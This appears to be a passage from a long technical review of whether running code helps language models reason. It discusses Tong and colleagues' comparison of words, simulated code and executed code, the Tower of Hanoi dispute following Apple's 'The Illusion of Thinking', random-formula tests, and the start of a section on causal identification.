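Tong and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the problem instances, keeping all 18 attempts at an instance together, and recalculating the differences. The interval for writing code is narrow, so any average benefit or harm from writing a program without running it was probably well under one percentage point.

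Individual models differed slightly from the average. GPT-4o mini scored 1.2 points lower with simulated code than with words (*p* = 0.007), while Codestral, which specialises in programming, scored 0.8 points higher (*p* = 0.03). Only the GPT-4o mini result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six models. Running the code raised every model's score by 23 to 37 points.

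The gain varied much more between tasks. Tong and colleagues grouped the tasks by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input:

| Tasks | Instances | Words only (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 arithmetic tasks | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| 6 NP-hard tasks | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| 16 tasks whose work grows with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
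| 1 binary search task | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| 4 selection and string-matching tasks | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 other tasks | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

NP-hard tasks include finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, for which the known exact methods slow down sharply as the number of cities grows. The six NP-hard tasks and the three arithmetic tasks account for about three-quarters of the total gain from running code, partly because they make up nearly half the instances. The 31-point figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems, and a different set of algorithm tasks could give a much smaller or larger one.

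Running a program can also do more than remove slips. One of the available libraries, PuLP, lets a program describe an optimisation problem in a few lines and pass it to a specialised solver. A model can't trace the solver's search line by line, because the solver's code isn't in the program. Some of the gain on the NP-hard tasks may therefore come from access to a good algorithm that the model didn't have to write.

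### Separating spoiled programs from lucky recoveries

Tong and colleagues used some simple probability to show where the gap between simulated and executed code comes from. Risk here means the probability of a wrong answer. Let *C* be the event that the program returns the right answer when Python runs it, and ¬*C* the event that it doesn't. Two other quantities describe the simulation:

- *e_C* is the probability that the model's answer is wrong even though its program works.
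- *r* is the probability that the model's answer is right even though its program fails.

With executed code, the answer is wrong whenever the program fails:

executed risk = P(¬*C*)

With simulated code, the answer can be wrong in two ways. The program may work but the model simulates it incorrectly, or the program may fail and the model doesn't recover:

simulated risk = P(*C*)*e_C* + P(¬*C*)(1 − *r*)

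Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels P(¬*C*) and leaves:

simulated risk − executed risk = P(*C*)*e_C* − P(¬*C*)*r*

P(*C*)*e_C* is the share of all attempts in which the program works but the model gets the wrong answer when simulating it. Tong and colleagues put it at 33.08%. P(¬*C*)*r* is the share in which the program fails but the model still answers correctly, which was 1.61%. The difference of 31.47 points equals the gap between the two scores.

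These figures are enough to fill in the full table of paired outcomes, as percentages of all attempts:

| | Executed code right | Executed code wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated code right | 15.76 | 1.61 | 17.37 |
| Simulated code wrong | 33.08 | 49.55 | 82.63 |
| Total | 48.84 | 51.16 | 100 |

Dividing 33.08 by 48.84 gives an *e_C* of about 68%, so the models gave a wrong answer in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they had just written a working program. Dividing 1.61 by 51.16 gives an *r* of about 3%, so the models almost never reached the right answer by themselves when the program failed.

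The equation would hold for any test with paired outcomes, so the exact match confirms only that the published figures are consistent. It still shows that running the code lost very few correct answers, which the averages alone could not show.

Even the 1.61% probably overstates how often a model noticed and repaired a faulty program. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may ignore its program and answer directly from the question. Some programs also failed only because they ran out of time, so they may have had no mistake to repair.

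### Where simulation goes wrong

Models simulated code much more reliably in other experiments. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models 427 short programs with 12 inputs each and asked what would happen when the programs ran. The models were right 85 to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on over 90% of the valid inputs. Tong and colleagues also tested this model, and it scored 50.2% when its code was executed but 20.5% when it simulated the code, so it simulated at most 41% of its working programs correctly.

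Several differences between the two tests could explain this. Abdollahi and colleagues supplied the programs, which averaged only 8 to 12 lines, and told the models to follow the order of execution and the changes in each variable. Tong and colleagues asked for a program, a simulation and an answer in a single structured response, often for problems with much more data.

Abdollahi and colleagues then read the transcripts and sorted the failures into nine groups. Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors, such as evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, or miscounting a list of 100 items as 96. Other failures involved no arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 treated a loop that should never run as if it counted from −11 up to −1, and Gemini traced a program correctly to the output "aaayyyaba" but then reported "aaayyyaab".

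Giving the models a tool corrected 58% of the computation errors. The other 42% remained, even though these are the errors a tool should help with most, so labelling an error as computational is not enough to predict that a tool will fix it. Running the whole program avoids the problem because the model no longer has to decide which steps to hand over to the tool.

### What writing the program contributes

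The tie between words and simulated code suggests that, for these models and tasks, writing a program helped only if a computer ran it. But the program still matters, because Python can't run an explanation in words. The experiment didn't test a plan written in prose with perfect execution, so it can't show how much of the 31 points came from the program and how much from the computer. Experiments with Tower of Hanoi address the same question by taking execution away from a model that already has a working program.

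The tie could also have arisen because a model simulating its code doesn't have to base its answer on the program. If it wrote some code and then reasoned about the question much as it would have anyway, the two scores would be close even if careful simulation would have helped.

To check whether code leaves out anything useful, Tong and colleagues had models translate programs back into words, then gave models the question with either one of these translations or an explanation originally written in words. Across three models, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. In a more detailed check, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with translations than with original explanations. It scored 32.7% with only the question, 55.7% with an original explanation, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with a translation, depending on how many example translations the translator had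 seen. Either the programs lacked something that the explanations contained, or the translations lost it.

Tong and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, code is never a worse form of reasoning than words. The proof treats each piece of reasoning as a core, which determines the answer, and surface details such as phrasing and variable names. It assumes that code and words share the same core, and that words add extra random variation that contains no information about the answer. A linear formula then predicts the answer from the core and the surface details. If the formula gives the surface details weights *v*, the expected squared error with code minus the expected squared error with words is:

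*v*ᵀ(Σ_code − Σ_words)*v*

Each Σ measures how much the surface details vary. The result can't be positive because the proof assumes that words vary at least as much as code in every direction.

The theorem is correct, but that assumption already contains most of its conclusion. A real explanation might include a useful observation that the program leaves out, and a language model is not a linear formula. The proof also treats variable names as irrelevant detail, although descriptive names helped Codex in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The theorem is also consistent with code being far better than words, so it doesn't explain why the two performed equally well.

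The value of execution also depends on whether code can express the whole task. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested an older GPT-3 model on 23 tasks that ranged from multi-step arithmetic to recommending films. The model scored 72% when it reasoned in words. When it wrote programs and Python ran them, it scored 48%, because a program can't easily judge whether a sentence is sarcastic or which foods are fruits. When the model simulated every line itself and wrote down the variables as it went, it scored 63%. It scored highest, at 84%, when Python ran the lines it could and the model filled in the results of the others.

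For example, a program that counts the countries on a list of places visited needs the fact that Mumbai is in India. In the combined method, the model supplies that fact and Python keeps the count. A program can compute the answers to all of Tong and colleagues' tasks, so their experiment measures the effect of running code where it should help most.

### Programs that run and return wrong answers

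Even with code execution, 51% of attempts failed. Tong and colleagues sorted these failures by what happened when Python ran the program. They left out cases where the program finished but their software couldn't read its output.

| Outcome | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Ran and returned a wrong answer | 70.4 |
| Crashed while running | 11.6 |
| Contained a syntax error | 9.3 |
| Ran out of time | 8.7 |

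They take the large share of wrong answers as evidence that errors often come from the program's specification and not from the computer that runs it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the models framed the problems badly, because a program can also return a wrong answer when the model had the right plan but made a mistake in the code.

The invented question about neighbouring numbers shows why the output alone can't settle this. A model might overlook the rule about neighbours and write a program that adds up the whole list. The program returns 18, and this is a framing failure. Another model might understand the rule and choose the right method, but split the update into two lines:

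```
take = skip + x
skip = max(take, skip)
```

The second line now uses the new value of `take` when it needs the old one. This program also returns 18, but because of a coding mistake, which is a computation failure. Ran and colleagues identified framing failures by predicting the wrong number that a mistaken method would produce, but even that check would misclassify this error as a framing failure. An evaluator would have to read the program and compare it with the model's plan.

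The other outcomes are just as hard to classify. Time-outs accounted for 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures, compared with 2 to 6% for the other five models. A program that tries every possible tour of 20 cities may be correct but take far too long. Choosing a method is part of framing, so some of these time-outs could be framing failures, while others may come from inefficient code.

The ten tasks in the last row of the earlier table include sorting, scheduling and finding shortest paths. No model got a right answer on any of them by any route, in 1,908 attempts per route. These are standard textbook algorithms, and the same models solved about 70% of the NP-hard instances with executed code, so it seems unlikely that none of them could write a program to sort a list. A more plausible explanation is that their answers didn't match the format or convention the checker expected.

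McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024) found this kind of problem in earlier work on CLRS-30, *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, which gave GPT-4 a code interpreter and their own wording of the thirty problems. On 24 of the problems, GPT-4 outperformed neural networks trained specially for the suite. Where it did worse, the expected answer often depended on choices the question hadn't fully specified. For example, a search through a network can visit neighbouring points in more than one valid order, but the benchmark accepts only the order that starts with the lowest number. When the prompt stated this rule, GPT-4 sometimes applied it to the wrong part of the algorithm.

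McLeish and colleagues asked GPT-4 to schedule tasks with a particular algorithm from 1985, and they also marked it wrong when it solved the problem with a better method, as it often did. Two other problems required a large table of intermediate results instead of the solution itself. Whether solving a problem by another method counts as a failure depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A model that does this has arguably framed the task wrongly, but it has still solved the underlying problem.

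It isn't clear how much of this carries over to Tong and colleagues' version of the tasks. If it does, the effect could be large, because the ten tasks with no right answers and the four selection and string-matching tasks at 7.5% together account for about two-fifths of all failures with executed code. Faulty scoring on the ten tasks would not explain the gap between simulated and executed code, since those tasks contribute nothing to it. But it would make the 51% failure rate a poor estimate of how often models misunderstand algorithm problems.

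### Newer models

Tong and colleagues tested two frontier models and two newer coding models on smaller sets of 350 instances. The published percentages leave out attempts without a scorable answer, and the number left out differs between routes. The table gives each published score, followed by the score when those attempts are counted as wrong.

| Model | Words only (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
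|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 / 42.6 | 41.4 / 41.4 | 54.0 / 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 / 49.7 | 73.4 / 33.1 | 77.5 / 30.6 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7 / 47.7 | 47.7 / 47.7 | 56.0 / 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2 / 29.7 | 26.9 / 26.9 | 56.2 / 48.0 |

GPT-5.4 fits the original pattern but gains less from running code. Writing a program made little difference by itself, while running it added 12.6 points, or 8.6 if the 26 missing answers count as wrong. The gain is smaller mainly because GPT-5.4 does much better than the earlier models without execution.

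The Claude Opus 4.6 figures neither support nor refute the main result, that writing code makes no difference. The model's published score is 21 points higher with simulated code than with words, but that comparison uses 330 answers in words and only 158 with simulated code. If the missing answers were mostly on hard problems, the score with simulated code would be higher even if writing code had no effect. Counting all the missing answers as wrong reverses the order of the three routes. The true effect could lie almost anywhere between these extremes.

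Grok Code Fast 1's apparent gain from execution also disappears if missing answers count as wrong. Tong and colleagues conclude that their findings generally hold for frontier models, but only GPT-5.4's results clearly support this. To compare the three routes fairly, they would need to score them on the same instances and report unusable answers separately, since some of those answers may be interface failures.

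Stronger reasoning also reduces the number of working programs for which a model gets the output wrong when simulating them. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gave models 400 cases based on real programs and disabled all tools. Each program had one input that produced a short run and one that produced a longer run. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the output correctly on 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. At its lowest setting, it was correct on 46.2% and 32.9%.

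The risk equation gives a rough estimate of how much an interpreter adds. Suppose a model writes a working program for half of all tasks and never recovers when the program fails. If it simulates long runs as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did with high reasoning, *e_C* is 23% and execution adds 11.5 percentage points. At the lowest setting, *e_C* is 67% and execution adds 33.5 points. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different programs. But the same interpreter could look about three times as valuable just because the evaluator chose a lower reasoning setting.

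Long calculations remain difficult even at high reasoning settings. Four models at such settings predicted the output of the same Python programs on a shorter and a longer run. In 1,372 comparisons between the two runs, 339 answers went from right to wrong on the longer run, while 26 went from wrong to right. The longer inputs could also lead to larger numbers, different branches of the program and longer outputs, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. On one routine from a widely used network-analysis library, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other models answered none correctly.

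## Tower of Hanoi and other tasks with many steps

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A few lines of code solve it, but the solution can take thousands of moves, so knowing the method is very different from carrying it out. In 2025 the puzzle became the centre of a public dispute over whether language models can reason.

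### Why *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves

The largest disk can't move until all the smaller ones are out of the way on the spare peg. The player therefore has to move the other *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its goal, and then move the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then:

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and *n* take 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. The same reasoning gives a program:

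```
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The program is as short for twenty disks as for three. A model with a code interpreter only has to write these five lines, while a model without one has to write out every move and keep track of the disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the puzzle, along with eight others, because adding disks lengthens the solution without changing the rules.

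### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a test of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the models four puzzles and no tools:

- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping: *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line, with one empty space between them, have to swap sides. This takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
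- River Crossing: *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each compared with a version that answers without long reasoning. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers knew whether each solution was right and, if not, where the first error occurred.

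On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of all the models fell to almost zero. On Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

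Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive method to the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one, and took the result as evidence that the models are poor at carrying out logical steps. An illegal move by a model that has the right method is a computation failure.

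*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt of this kind. A small Qwen model began the 7-disk puzzle correctly but wrote an illegal move at step 23 of 127. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps, then wrote that all the disks had reached the goal. A model can also choose a legal move but record the result wrongly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example from a task of sorting a list by swapping neighbours. A model swapped the second and third numbers in 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. The result should have been 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the model wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 and continued from there.

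The result with the supplied method is less convincing for Checker Jumping. The pseudocode in that prompt was a search that tries each legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still had to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026) has a better design. Its prompt gives the optimal strategy for both puzzles, and the model writes the resulting position after every move, so an evaluator can tell whether the model chose a bad move or recorded the position incorrectly.

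### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), came within days. It argued that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits, that the models had often written that they were stopping for this reason, and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. The objections still need an answer because other researchers took them up.

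The number of disks at which an answer hits the limit depends on how the model writes the moves. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate about 8 tokens per move. At that rate, the list of moves would take about 2,000 tokens for eight disks and would pass the 64,000-token limit at thirteen, or somewhat earlier if the chain of thought is included. The limit therefore makes failure almost certain on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above twelve disks from a revised version of their paper. But the limit can't easily explain failures at eight disks.

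The position of the first error also suggests that output limits weren't the main cause of the failures. With eight disks, the models typically went wrong after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of 1,023. Running out of space would cut a solution short, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move that early.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether long answers caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

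The objection to River Crossing was correct. A three-person boat can't carry more than five pairs across under the rules. Apple's original test used that boat for larger groups and counted every attempt as a failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which can take about 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

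Shojaee and colleagues now report River Crossing results only for fewer than six pairs. They point out that their models mostly failed with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it even though it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The number of moves is therefore not the only source of difficulty, and models may fail on different puzzles for different reasons.

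### How small slips produce a collapse

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that the models failed at execution rather than reasoning, partly because small, independent errors add up over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a sharp collapse without a sudden loss of ability at any particular size.

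Apple's figures partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move over 255 moves. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and its performance did collapse at nine disks.

Other results fit a constant error rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If the model made errors at a constant rate per move, the first error would come at about the same point on average in both puzzles. The larger puzzle seems to have affected how the model worked from early on, perhaps because the model tried to shorten its answer.

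Shojaee and colleagues also repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 always choosing its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The model still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not slips, since the most probable token can be wrong.

Language models don't always fail on long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The paper acknowledges that a program could have solved the puzzle, but the aim was to test whether such systems can remain reliable over many steps.

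Much of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" covers. Apple's researchers count carrying out logical steps as reasoning, while Khan and colleagues treat it as a separate skill. Both sides can accept that a model given the method in its prompt fails at eight disks. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, warns against drawing large conclusions about what language models can never do from one paper, since researchers have long argued over whether limits like these matter in practice.

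### The same puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang reran Apple's puzzles with tools in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (July 2025). They tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen 3 with and without its thinking mode, on puzzle sizes from 3 to 13, with five attempts at each size. Besides executed and simulated code, they tried a scratchpad that carried notes and partial answers across up to five rounds, so the solution didn't have to fit in a single output.

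The table shows how many of its five attempts DeepSeek-R1 got right.

| Puzzle and size | No tools | Simulated code | Scratchpad | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 7 blocks | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
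| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Python ran the code, all four models solved Tower of Hanoi every time at every size. Without execution, none of them ever solved it with nine or more disks. The scratchpad eased the output limit but didn't help here, which is further evidence that length alone was not the problem. Simulated code did little better than no tools on Tower of Hanoi, much as Tong and colleagues found for other algorithms.

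The other puzzles are harder to interpret. With executed code, each model scored the same on a given puzzle at all six sizes. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved Blocks World in one of five attempts whether there were 3 blocks or 13. Each attempt probably produced one general program that was used for every size. If so, each model's score on a puzzle is based on five programs rather than thirty separate attempts.

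Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat sizes for River Crossing, which would make the puzzle impossible for seven or more pairs. Yet they credit DeepSeek-R1 with four correct answers out of five at 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted invalid solutions.

No model solved Checker Jumping by any method, and Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools. But three checkers of each colour and one space can form only 140 arrangements, so a program could try them all almost instantly. As with the algorithm tasks on which every model scored zero, a mismatch with what the grading program required is at least as likely an explanation as the puzzle's difficulty. A reader would need to see the failed programs to decide.

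Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o4-mini, using Python, both solved River Crossing with up to five pairs by exhaustive search. With twenty pairs and a boat that holds four, GPT-4o rejected search as too slow, ran a plausible-looking rule instead and returned an invalid solution. The interpreter executed the plan correctly, so the failure lay in how GPT-4o framed the problem. The o4-mini model also started with a bad plan, but it tested the plan in Python, found that it failed and switched to one that worked.

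These are single conversations, so they don't show how often either model behaves this way. In the second, the interpreter helped o4-mini choose a better method as well as carry it out, so an evaluator who credited the whole improvement to computation would overestimate how well the model had framed the problem by itself.

### Letting the environment track the disks

A code interpreter works out each move, keeps track of the disks and writes the list of moves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues relieved the model only of keeping track of the disks. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated Tower of Hanoi. The model called a tool to move each disk, and the environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position and the full history after each call.

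If the models had been failing only because they lost track of the disks, the interactive version should have delayed the collapse. Instead, they collapsed at a smaller number of disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. This is more surprising because a model can recover from any position in the interactive version, while a single illegal move spoils a written solution.

The models mostly failed by looping back to earlier positions. With eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a continuation they had already tried. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns to propose moves. Most of those dialogues contained no illegal moves but never reached the goal, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks.

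The table compares the main Tower of Hanoi tests by which jobs they left to the model.

| Test | Method | Each move | Positions of disks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, puzzle only | Model | Model | Model | Collapse from 7 or 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, method supplied | Prompt | Model | Model | Collapse at about the same size |
| Su and colleagues, interactive | Model | Model | Environment | Collapse at a smaller size than in their own baseline |
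| Song and colleagues, executed code | Model | Program | Program | No collapse up to 13 disks |

The collapse disappeared only when a program chose the moves. Su and colleagues suggest that the models were following fixed patterns rather than reasoning, but a computation failure could look much the same. To find the right move partway through, a player who knows the recursive method has to start with the largest disk and work down, deciding at each level where the smaller stack needs to go. The environment displays the disks but doesn't do this calculation. The prompt didn't explain the method either, so a model could have failed because it didn't know the method or couldn't apply it.

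Su and colleagues also ran each test only once, with at most eight disks, and didn't test reasoning models in the interactive condition. Choosing moves one call at a time may have made the task harder, for example by discouraging the model from planning ahead. The result is good evidence that tracking the disks is not the only difficulty, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a code interpreter, because the models didn't have one.

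### Does a working program show reasoning?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* also reports a test in which models had to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. The paper presents this as proof that the models understand the puzzle.

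Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model might reproduce one without understanding it. They compare this to a student asking to use software for the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise for beginners in programming, so a model may well remember the recursive method instead of working it out. It would write the same five lines either way, and running them only confirms that they are correct. Recalling the right method is still useful, and it shows that the model matched the question to a suitable program. But it doesn't show whether the model could find a method for a puzzle it had never seen.

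A score obtained without the interpreter can still mix recall with reasoning, because solutions written out move by move are online too. Su and colleagues point out that a model may remember the whole sequence for a small puzzle. Apple's researchers suggest that River Crossing was harder partly because larger examples are rare in training data.

An evaluator could change the puzzle so that the standard program fails, for example by starting the disks in a random legal arrangement across all three pegs. That program assumes a single stack, so a model that only reproduced it from memory would make illegal moves, while one that could reason about the recursion could adapt it. Generating a new problem for every question would be more thorough.

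### Random formulas that no model could have memorised

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a test of this kind in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the examples in the training data. Each question contains a random formula made of terms, and the model has to find the next term from the earlier terms and some examples.

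Every input is a row of bits, each on (1) or off (0). Each term depends on its own switch bit and three of twelve data bits. It equals 1 if all four bits are on, and 0 otherwise. A row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 labelled rows in which the next term is always switched on and all later terms are off. It must name the next term's three data bits. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess succeeds about 0.45% of the time.

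To illustrate a step with a smaller, invented example, suppose there are five data bits and each term uses two of them. The first known term uses bits 1 and 2, and the second uses bits 2 and 4.

| Row | Known terms switched on | Data bits on | Label | Known terms equal to 1 | Value of the next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Both | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
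| C | Both | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In row A, one known term equals 1, but the label is 0, so the total is even. The next term must therefore also equal 1, which means both of its bits are among 1, 2, 3 and 5. Row B limits them to 3, 4 and 5. Only 3 and 5 are in both lists, so they are the answer, and row C is consistent with this.

As *g* grows, the model has to do more calculation, but it uses the same method and doesn't need more rows. With 255 known terms, about half are switched on in any row, so the model has to evaluate around 4,000 terms over 32 rows. A single mistake within a row reverses the value it calculates for the next term.

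Koplow and colleagues also checked for shortcuts by simulating solvers that were given only the known terms, only the labelled rows, or part of each. None could solve the task with 31 or more known terms.

They gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without a code interpreter.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
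|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, both models fell close to chance. With code, neither collapsed over the range tested. With 255 terms, Sol answered 44 of 46 completed questions correctly, and four more failed because of server errors. Small Qwen3 models also collapsed without tools, by 31 terms. With code, the versions trained to reason stayed accurate as the number of terms grew, while the others did better than without tools but still became less accurate.

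The formulas are random, so a model can't recall the answer, and no famous program exists for this puzzle. A model might still know the individual techniques from training, and a program could avoid some of the deduction by testing all 220 sets of bits, but the model would still have to understand how the terms produce the label. The results are therefore strong evidence that both frontier models could set up the problem and that their failures on long formulas without tools were mostly errors in computation. They don't show that the models can handle deeper ideas with tools, because a question with 255 terms needs the same idea as one with 15.

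### Keeping the program but losing the interpreter

As with the algorithm tasks, the improvement could have come from writing code rather than running it. The extra turns might also have given a model a chance to notice mistakes. Koplow and colleagues tested these possibilities with the two Qwen3 reasoning models. They first let a model solve a step with 31 known terms by writing and running a program. They then kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run code. The model received new rows for the next step, made a prediction and had up to three chances to revise it.

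The 30-billion-parameter model was right 0.4% of the time on its first prediction and did no better after revising. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 0%. Koplow and colleagues ran 500 trials for each model and attempt, and all of these scores are about what guessing would give. The models were given a correct method and still couldn't carry it out, so neither the program nor the chance to reconsider explains the earlier success.

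This control isolates execution more directly than the Tower of Hanoi tests do. Apple's prompt supplied a general method, whereas here each model had written its own program and seen it work on the previous step. However, both models were near chance at this length without tools, so the control shows only that a program didn't fix their poor performance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten of its 15-term questions without tools, and a working program might help a model like that on somewhat longer formulas. Koplow and colleagues didn't run the control on either frontier model.

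They also varied how many times a model could run code with 127 known terms. One run was often enough for the larger Qwen model, but the smaller one needed several rounds of running and debugging its program. With only one run, many of the smaller model's coding mistakes would have remained and might have looked like a failure to understand the problem.

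## Causal questions about real data

Causal questions are useful for finding framing failures in models that have a code interpreter, because choosing what to calculate is part of the task. Finding out whether tutoring raises exam scores, for example, requires deciding which pupils to compare and what to hold constant, and the same data can give different answers depending on those choices. In a puzzle such as Tower of Hanoi, the rules are fixed, so it's clear what to calculate once they are understood.

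### Identification and estimation

Causal analysis has two steps. The first, identification, is choosing a research design that would reveal the effect, given some assumptions about how the data arose. The second, estimation, is computing the size of the effect from the data, usually with a standard error to show the estimate's uncertainty.

Suppose a school randomly picks 100 of its 200 pupils for tutoring, and the tutoring works by getting more of them to do their homework.

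| | Did homework | Did no homework | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 80 pupils, average 70 | 20 pupils, average 50 | 66 |
| Not tutored | 40 pupils, average 70 | 60 pupils, average 50 | 58 |

Tutoring raised the average score by 8 points. An analyst might control for homework by comparing tutored and untutored pupils who did the same amount. Both groups average 70 among pupils who did homework and 50 among those who didn't, so the estimated effect is now zero. The arithmetic is correct, and a code interpreter would return the same result. But tutoring works through homework, so holding homework constant removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

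Sometimes an analyst does need to control for a third variable. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. This can happen if the age group that recovers more often is also more likely to take the drug. Age affects who takes the drug, but the drug can't change anyone's age, so the right comparison is within age groups. The calculation is the same as in the homework example, so the analyst has to know what causes what to decide whether to use it.

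### Scoring the design and the number separately

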